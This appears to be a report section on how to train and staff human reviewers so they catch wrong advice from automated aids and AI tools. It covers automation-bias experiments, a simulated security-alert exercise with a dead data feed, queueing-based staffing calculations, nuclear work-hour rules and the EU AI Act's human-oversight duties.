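Reviewers can work with a system for years without learning where it fails, because they seldom find out when its advice was wrong. Training can deliberately show them these errors. It can also teach procedures, explain how the system works, or have reviewers practise the job without it. Ideally, training would also help them reject advice that is wrong for reasons the course didn't cover.

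### Procedures and explanations

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, compared teaching procedures alone with explaining the device first. Forty people learned ten procedures for making a light flash on a small control panel, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned what was supposedly inside the panel, through a story based on *Star Trek*. In the story, power flowed through a booster to two accumulators, a selector connected one of them to the ship's phasers, and the flashing light meant that the phasers had fired. Both groups had the same training in the procedures.

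People who knew the story learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. This saved them about 760 seconds, but the story had taken 1,141 seconds to learn, so their training was longer overall. Across three tests, they used a correct procedure in 80% of trials, compared with 67% for the rote group. A week after training, the gap was smaller (79% and 71%). The people who knew the story were also better at leaving out needless steps, which the researchers had deliberately put into some of the procedures.

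In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves, and only five of them knew the story. On their first run through the malfunctions, those five tried about 9 actions per malfunction and the others about 23. By the last run, both groups needed about 8. The story had helped people handle faults they hadn't been taught. Trial and error also worked eventually, but an air defence crew can't use it to learn which tracks are friendly.

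The explanation also made people more likely to give up without pressing the firing button when pressing it would have succeeded, because they had wrongly decided that the device could not work. The published proportions imply that this happened in about 5% of trials in the group that knew the story and under 2% in the rote group. This error resembles a mistaken override, because people used reasoning to reject something that worked.

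Most participants got one malfunction wrong. An indicator showed that the main accumulator was working, but the phasers did not fire. This meant the phasers themselves were broken, so trying the other accumulator could not help. A week after training, only 2 of the 18 people who knew the story handled this correctly, compared with 4 of the 19 who did not know it. Most participants tried the other accumulator anyway. They seem to have merged several malfunction procedures into one habit, which knowing the story did not overcome.

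Kieras, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, concludes that an explanation of a system helps when people can use it to infer the exact steps to take, and that knowing the system's overall purpose or principles does not matter. This fits the result of Rismani and colleagues, whose longer video taught people how a language model generates text but did not help them reject misspelt suggestions. Someone reviewing alerts would get more use from a fact such as "the tool treats missing records as a sign that nothing happened", because it implies a check to make.

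Rules of thumb are a simpler alternative to a full explanation. In one experiment, trainee operators from the chemical industry spent four hours on a simulated plant, and some of them learned general rules for handling unfamiliar faults. A week later, this group diagnosed faults better than the others but was more tired and did worse on a secondary task. Reviewers with a full queue might struggle to keep using such rules for a whole shift.

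None of these participants received wrong advice from an automated aid. The experiments are good evidence that the right explanation helps people deal with an unfamiliar fault, but only indirect evidence that it helps them overrule a machine.

### Meeting the system's failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the life-support simulator at Manzey's Berlin laboratory to test whether people catch more of an aid's failures after experiencing some in training. In this version, the aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and also diagnosed the fault. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* reports results for 23 engineering students. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. In the test that followed, it missed two faults and then,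 at the end, gave a wrong diagnosis.

At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group seems to have learned from a single failure during the test what it had not learned from the warning. But 74% of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with little difference between the two groups.

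Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Again, the training helped only with the kind of failure the trainees had experienced.

| Failure met in training | What improved | What did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | Checking the aid's diagnoses | Checking the plant when the aid reported no fault |
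| Missed alarms | Checking the plant when the aid reported no fault, and catching the first missed alarm | Checking the aid's diagnoses, and rejecting a wrong one |

Bahner and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people should not lose trust in a function that works. They recommend that training include failures of every function. That is possible for an aid with two functions, but no course can include every way a complex system might fail.

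The 88-student experiment in *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, provides stronger evidence about wrong diagnoses. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 2 accepted the critical one (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only seven people. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail opened 97% of the readings they needed to check its correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92%, and this gap lasted throughout the session.

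The earlier failure came at the start of the test session rather than in training, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would last until the following week. It also didn't test whether the lesson carried over to a different kind of failure, because both failures were wrong diagnoses. In both this experiment and the one on missed alarms, the researchers measured how often people accepted wrong diagnoses but not how often they rejected correct ones, so a student who had come to distrust everything the aid proposed would have looked like a success.

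*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with these results if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people still accepted the wrong diagnosis after experiencing a similar failure. But if "prevent" means reduce, the 88-student experiment is evidence against the review's conclusion about training.

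### Practice without the aid

All the students in these two experiments had first learned to diagnose faults by hand. About three-quarters of those in the missed-alarm experiment still accepted a wrong diagnosis, so being able to do the job without the aid was not enough. The manual practice may have helped, but neither experiment had a group that skipped it, so they cannot show how much difference it made.

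Reviewers who can't judge a case themselves will rarely find grounds to disagree with the system, and skills may fade without practice, as Casner and colleagues' study of pilots suggests. But switching the aid off prepares people for its absence, which is a different problem from wrong advice. In another process-control experiment, people who had come to depend on an aid lost much more accuracy when it gave a wrong answer than when it was unavailable. An analyst who handles tickets well without the AI assistant may still accept its wrong verdict when it is switched back on.

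Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, leave open whether air defence crews should learn first with less automation, but they give two reasons in favour. Beginners on a manual system can start with simple situations and progress to harder ones, whereas a highly automated system may give them little to do at any stage. They also cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that systems which filter information can hide the patterns beginners must see to become experts.

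### The Army laboratory's proposals for air defence crews

After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues proposed that trainers first analyse the job as it is now, then write scenarios that force crews to make the decisions it requires. The scenarios should be hard enough that crews make mistakes, reconsider and change their plans. The inquiry had criticised Patriot training for its drills, and the laboratory argued that crews trained mainly in routines do not learn to solve new problems.

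The proposals emphasize *deliberate practice*, which is long-term work on a skill under a coach who gives frequent feedback. The laboratory's researchers had often seen Patriot units run through scenarios without close supervision. They call this free play and do not count it as deliberate practice. In their plan, crews learn in a review after each exercise whether a decision was right and why. A crew that held fire on a friendly aircraft by a lucky guess would then learn which evidence should have made them doubt the classification.

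Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same people, who begin to recognise it and "game" it. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, also warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the course, because they are examples of a wider class of failures. A crew that practises many times on a descending Tornado may learn only a routine for that scenario.

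The laboratory also wanted crews to know how reliable the system is in different situations and why it fails in some of them. The Army would first have to learn this itself by testing the system to its limits. Such training comes close to teaching a mental model of the system. However, Hawley and colleagues are unsure whether even well-prepared operators could use this knowledge to decide when to trust the system, and they call for experiments to test this.

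They based these proposals on research into expertise and on comparisons with organisations such as air traffic control, which trains its staff for far longer. Hawley and Mares write that problems the laboratory had already identified reappeared while a Patriot unit prepared for the 2006 software test, and that the unit's training did not address them adequately. This is evidence against the Army's existing training, but it is not a test of the laboratory's alternative.

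A proper test would train some crews with each method and then give all of them misclassified tracks of a kind they had never seen. It would also have to include tracks that really were missiles and count how often crews wrongly held fire, since that mistake can kill people too.

### Seeded faults and airport screening

Seeded faults can continue to test people at work after a training course ends. In airport security, for example, software sometimes inserts a fictional weapon or bomb into an X-ray image of a passenger's bag while a screener is checking it. A message then tells the screener that the threat was fictional if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. The software records the result either way, and managers can use the scores to decide who needs more training.

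The score for fictional threats counts only the threats a screener catches, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Managers also need to know how often the screener flags ordinary bags. If two screeners each catch 80% of the fictional threats, but one flags 5% of ordinary bags and the other 20%, the first is much better at telling threats from harmless objects.

A month's score can also be misleading because it may rest on few images. A screener who catches 80% of fictional threats in the long run and sees 30 a month will score below 75% about one month in four by chance alone. If the airport retrains everyone who scores below 75%, this screener's next score will probably be higher even if the retraining was useless, because of regression to the mean. To find out whether retraining works, the airport could at first retrain only a random half of those who fell below the mark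 and compare the two halves.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the test images, particularly if the software reuses a small collection or the inserted objects look slightly artificial. Suppose a screener recognises 40% of the fictional threats as tests and flags them all, but catches only 60% of the rest. The screener would score 76% but have only a 60% chance of detecting a real threat. Managers can check for this by comparing the screener's scores on new and previously seen images.

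Seeded faults may improve vigilance as well as measure it, because reviewers encounter faults more often. Managers would still have to watch for false alarms, which increased in the image-labelling experiments as targets became more common.

An organisation that uses seeded faults with alert reviewers has to plant wrong advice, for example by adding a fictional attack to the queue that the system labels harmless. The false label would test whether an analyst can overrule the system, as well as whether they notice attacks. The organisation must be able to reveal the test before anyone disconnects a computer or wakes a colleague because of it.

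### An exercise with a dead data feed

Suppose an AI tool in a security operations centre gives each alert a verdict and a confidence score. For alerts about staff computers, it relies on a feed of records showing which programs have run. A trainee has an hour to review 30 alerts. The trainee has learned what the tool's inputs are, but nobody has mentioned that one might fail.

The tool is right about the first 15 alerts. The instructor then cuts the feed, and no error message appears. The tool treats missing records as a sign that nothing happened, so it labels the next ten computer alerts harmless with 96% confidence. Four of them are real attacks. The remaining five alerts concern email, which the tool can judge without the feed, and it is right about all five.

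The trainee has three things to do:

- **Notice the failure.** The tool's evidence panel shows no records for any computer, although even an idle one normally sends some every few minutes. The time of the last record confirms that the feed has stopped.
- **Reject the wrong verdicts.** A verdict without data behind it may still be right. The trainee should check all ten computer alerts against the firewall's logs, which do not depend on the feed. The logs show four of the computers contacting an attacker's server.
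- **Escalate both problems.** The trainee should report the four attacks, and tell the shift leader and the people who maintain the feed when it stopped and which alerts it affected. Other analysts may have closed alerts on the strength of the same missing data.

The table shows scores for three imaginary trainees. One follows every verdict, one becomes suspicious and rejects every verdict after the feed stops, and one checks the firewall logs.

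| | Needed to pass | Follows every verdict | Rejects everything after the feed stops | Checks the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the dead feed before closing three affected alerts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, out of 4 | At least 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Right verdicts rejected (mistaken overrides), out of 26 | No more than 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Escalates the attacks found and lists the affected alerts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
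| Right final decisions, out of 30 | No pass mark | 26 | 19 | 28 |

The trainee who follows every verdict makes the right decision 87% of the time but misses all four attacks, so overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a trainee should pass. The suspicious trainee catches every attack but also rejects 11 correct verdicts. A trainee should therefore have to pass each of the first four rows separately. The limits here are examples, and an organisation should set its own according to how much harm each kind of error would do.

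One session is too short to certify anyone, because a trainee who would catch only 60% of such errors in the long run has about a 48% chance of catching at least three out of four. The instructor should repeat the exercise with different faults and explain the cause after each one. Before explaining it, the instructor could ask which other verdicts the tool probably got wrong, to see whether the trainee understands the failure or has only become suspicious of the tool.

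A later session should include a false cue, such as a public holiday when the feed works normally but carries very few records because most computers are off. The trainee should confirm that the feed is working and accept the tool's correct verdicts. Someone who has learned only that a quiet feed means trouble will wrongly override them.

The hardest session should come some weeks later and use a fault the trainee has never seen. For example, the feed might resend yesterday's records with today's times, so that the number of records and the time of the last one look normal. A trainee who has memorised the signs of a dead feed will probably miss this, but one who has learned to compare the feed with an independent source might notice that a computer switched off last night is still reporting new activity.

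## Staffing: workload calculations, fatigue limits and legal duties

The trainee in the dead-feed exercise had an hour for 30 alerts, or two minutes each. Even a reviewer who knows which log to check needs time to check it, and an organisation can estimate that time before the shift starts.

### How busy reviewers are and how long alerts wait

The basic figure is utilisation:

utilisation = alerts per hour × hours per review ÷ number of reviewers

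If 30 alerts arrive each hour and each takes six minutes to review, they create three hours of work per hour, so four reviewers are busy 75% of the time on average. Alerts arrive unevenly, so some will still come while all four are busy.

*Erlang C*, a formula from telephone engineering, estimates how often this happens. It assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), that the first free reviewer takes the oldest alert, and that no alert leaves the queue unreviewed. If *a* is the hours of work that arrive per hour and *c* is the number of reviewers, then

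P(an alert waits) = T / (S + T)

where T = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and S = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)!

With *a* = 3 and *c* = 4, T is 13.5 and S is 13, so 51% of alerts wait. The mean wait is that probability times the review time, divided by *c* − *a*, which comes to 3.1 minutes. Adding a fifth reviewer cuts these figures to 24% and 0.7 minutes.

Now suppose a data feed fails, doubling the alerts to 60 an hour. Each alert takes nine minutes because reviewers have to look elsewhere for the missing evidence. That creates nine hours of work every hour. Nine reviewers would have no slack and would fall behind whenever alerts bunched together, so the team needs at least ten.

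| | Utilisation | Alerts that wait | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 reviewers | 75% | 51% | 3.1 minutes | 10% |
| Normal, 5 reviewers | 60% | 24% | 0.7 minutes | 1% |
| Degraded, 10 reviewers | 90% | 67% | 6.0 minutes | 22% |
| Degraded, 11 reviewers | 82% | 43% | 1.9 minutes | 5% |

Four reviewers can finish only about 27 of these alerts an hour, so the backlog grows by about 33 an hour. After two hours, 67 alerts are waiting, and the newest will wait two and a half hours. If the feed then recovers, the backlog will take another ten hours to clear, because it contains ten reviewer-hours of work and the team has only one reviewer-hour to spare each hour.

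The team could instead keep up by cutting each review to four minutes, but that is less than half the time each case needs and would leave no slack.

Real queues are often longer than the formula predicts, because one fault can set off dozens of alerts at once. Reviewers may also hurry when they see a queue growing, which shortens the wait but weakens the review. The formula is best for estimating how many people a team needs to give each alert its full six or nine minutes.

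### From seats to people

A seat staffed day and night needs 168 hours of cover a week. If each employee provides 32 productive hours after leave, sickness, training and meetings, one seat requires 168 / 32 = 5.25 people. Four seats require 21 people and ten require about 53, which is a large staff to employ for a two-hour fault.

Training adds to the total. If each person spends two more hours a week practising without the system or working through planted errors, staffing one seat takes 5.6 people, and staffing four takes 22.4. Breaks also need cover. If four reviewers each take ten minutes off every hour and nobody replaces them, their utilisation during the rest of the hour rises from 75% to 90%.

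The calculation treats all staff as interchangeable, so it would not have revealed that the Army had let the experience of its Patriot crews fall by 2003. It also spreads the work evenly over the week, so a team that gets most of its alerts on weekday mornings needs a separate calculation for those hours.

### Workload, breaks and rotation

There is no well-tested limit on utilisation for people who review alerts. Researchers who study operators supervising several drones often treat about 70% as a warning level, but that figure comes mainly from simulators. Very low utilisation is also a problem, because people become worse at detecting signals during a quiet watch (the vigilance decrement).

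Alert volumes in some workplaces far exceed any sensible limit. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a figure of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care. At that rate, a nurse with two beds would hear an alarm about every two minutes, and spending one minute on each would take up nearly half the shift. The paper also cites a survey by the security vendor Vectra in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Spending six minutes on each alert would require at least 19 reviewers on duty at all times, which means employing about 100 people. Vectra sells products to address this problem, so its figures may be high, but a team with a tenth of that volume would still need at least two reviewers on duty at all times.

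Studies of nurses and industrial workers have linked long shifts and consecutive night shifts to more errors and injuries. Most are observational, and they count errors of every kind, so they can't show how many hours a reviewer can work before becoming more likely to miss wrong advice.

The evidence for breaks is more direct but comes from simpler tasks, such as Mackworth's clock test, in which a half-hour break helped. A reviewer returning to an alert queue also has to find out what happened during the break. If reviewers swap every half-hour and need three minutes to catch up, catching up takes a tenth of their time. Longer turns reduce that share but keep each person at the screen for longer.

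Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee AI agents, shared shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, and rotation between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same work. They also suggest that a missed seeded fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. These proposals draw on research in other fields, and the paper includes no trial of them with agents. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. A reviewer could, for example, meet a minimum review time by leaving the window open.

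### Work-hour limits at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the working hours of reactor operators, security officers and some other plant staff. *§ 26.205 Work hours* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the limits as of July 2026.

| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | At most 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | At most 26 hours of work |
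| Any 7 days | At most 72 hours of work |
| Between work periods | A break of at least 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
| Any 9 days | At least one break of 34 hours |
| Average over up to 6 weeks | At most 54 hours a week, or a minimum number of days off |

A rest break counts as work unless the person has a real opportunity to sleep. For operators on 12-hour shifts, the two options in the last row are equivalent, because the minimum of 2.5 days off a week leaves at most 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours. The Federal Register (2011) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked for the 54-hour average to be calculated over a calendar quarter. That would have allowed longer runs of heavy weeks than the six-week maximum averaging period does.

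These are outer limits and a poor guide to how many people to hire. At 54 hours a week, 3.1 people could cover a seat around the clock, compared with 5.25 in the earlier calculation, but only if nobody took leave or fell ill. The limits also restrict hours, not workload, so an operator who is busy for 95% of every 12-hour shift complies as fully as one who is busy for half of it.

Work-hour limits are looser during outages and emergencies. In the first 60 days of a reactor outage, operators working on the outage need only three days off in every 15, which on 12-hour shifts allows an average of 67 hours a week. Managers can also grant waivers, but according to eCFR, someone must first assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. In a declared emergency, a plant need not meet the limits, according to the copy of the rule on FindLaw. This exemption is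 reasonable, because sending an operator home halfway through an emergency could be more dangerous than keeping a tired one. But it means the limits do not ensure that reviewers are rested in the conditions where the automation is most likely to be wrong.

Plants must review hours and waivers every year to judge whether they have enough staff. A hospital or security team could review its overtime records for the same purpose, since a team that needs an exception every week is understaffed.

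The rule may soon change. The law firm Pillsbury describes an NRC proposal to let plants use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to stay on site. *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC expected to have its revised rules ready by 23 November 2026.

### When alerts outnumber reviewers

A team that cannot review every alert will make a better choice about what to give up if it decides before the queue overflows. The table applies five responses to the degraded example, in which four reviewers face 60 alerts an hour. At nine minutes per alert, they can review 20 an hour and stay at 75% utilisation.

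| Response | In the example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Call in reserve staff | Six more reviewers join the four | They arrive late and don't know the situation |
| Send fewer alerts | A higher threshold removes 40 alerts an hour | Real problems among the 40 go unseen |
| Review a sample | Reviewers check 20, and the system's verdict stands on 40 | Wrong verdicts among the 40 take effect |
| Slow the system | It handles 20 cases an hour | Urgent cases wait |
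| Stop the system | It handles none | People lose its help and must do the work by hand |

**Reserve staff** preserve the quality of review only if they come quickly. If six people arrive after an hour, 33 alerts are waiting. The ten reviewers then on duty can finish about 67 alerts an hour, only seven more than arrive. If the fault continues, they need another five hours to clear the backlog.

Raising the threshold and reviewing only the riskiest cases both depend on the system's own scores, which may be wrong. The security tool whose feed had failed gave its wrong verdicts 96% confidence, so a filter that sent reviewers only low-confidence cases would have hidden all four attacks from them.

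**Random sampling** avoids this weakness, though it misses most errors. Suppose six of the 60 verdicts in an hour are wrong. A random sample of 20 will contain two of the errors on average and has a 92% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who recognises an error has a reason to suspect the system and call for help. Part of every sample should therefore be random, even if reviewers spend most of their time on the cases that look most dangerous.

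**Slowing or stopping** the system works well for an AI agent whose tasks can wait, because the agent itself creates the work for reviewers. It works badly for a detector such as a patient monitor, because switching off the monitor does not stop the patient's decline. In 2003 the Air Force required specific permission for every Patriot shot, which Hawley thought took the system out of combat.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents, pause those with low priority or add reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions could go through automatically, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm. Reviewers would also have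 the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools or undo its work. These recommendations are sensible, but they are not the results of a trial, and an organisation would still have to find the right maximum for its own reviewers.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting a reviewer's workload automatically. In their example, a submarine sailor monitors security alerts for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby ships. When the crew was busy, fewer low-value alerts would reach the sailor. The software would handle some on its own, ask the sailor to check only the riskiest step of others, and send difficult cases ashore if the submarine could communicate. It would pass on more alerts when outside connections were open, because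 an intrusion would then be more likely.

Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that the vessel's data predicts how well the sailor reviews alerts, but nobody has tested this. They also warn that attackers may be able to influence the volume of alerts, yet their design uses that volume to estimate the sailor's capacity. An attacker who flooded the display could therefore make the software hide more alerts. Conklin and colleagues would keep a record of every hidden case and require the sailor to review a sample, which would help as long as someone had time to read the record.

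Checking one step may also be too little for long agent tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before the visible failure. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages are uncertain. They still suggest that a reviewer who reads the whole log has a good chance of finding the evidence, while one who checks only the final step may see a plausible answer and no sign of the error. An organisation that budgets two minutes per agent task is in effect limiting reviewers to the final step.

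### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties about what overseers must be able to understand and do, but it does not limit working hours. The duties apply to systems the Act classes as *high-risk*. The Act excludes military systems, so the duties would not protect an air defence crew, and most coding agents and security alert tools probably fall outside the high-risk class.

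Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
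- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital, for example, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the risk is serious enough.

Neither article specifies a number of reviewers, a maximum queue or a minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A team that needs ten reviewers and has four arguably lacks the necessary support, because an override button is little use to reviewers who have no time to assess the case. No court can test this interpretation until the duties apply.

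They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the wording of both articles unchanged. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses.

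The amendments also narrow the duties. A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys an existing model of alarm software in 2029 might therefore get no benefit from Article 14. The European Commission may also limit Article 14 for AI in regulated products where other product law protects people equally well.

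A separate duty on AI literacy is now weaker too. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the weaker duty matters most for other systems.

### Green's criticism and a reply

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight rely on abilities people lack. If people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, their oversight doesn't make it safe. Requiring oversight can also do harm, because an agency may point to the reviewer to justify a faulty algorithm and then blame the reviewer for its errors. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

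Much of the experimental evidence supports him. In the life-support experiment, for instance, researchers told students to check every diagnosis, which is close to warning them about automation bias, and 18 of 42 still followed the wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

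A defender of the Act can reply that Article 14 is a duty on the provider to make effective oversight possible, not just an instruction to the reviewer to be vigilant. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, the system fails the requirement. Reviewers' abilities also depend on conditions an organisation can change. Students who had already seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis much less often, and adding a fifth reviewer can give everyone time to check.

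This is a good answer to the claim that oversight rules must fail, but it depends on someone measuring whether the oversight works, and neither article requires a test with planted errors. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations plant errors among the cases awaiting approval and measure whether reviewers catch them. An organisation could also run the test twice, once at the normal workload and once with ample time. If reviewers catch 80% with ample time and 30% at their normal workload, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer alerts. If they catch 30% both times, more staff will not help, and Green's criticism holds for that system unless better training or a better display raises the figure.
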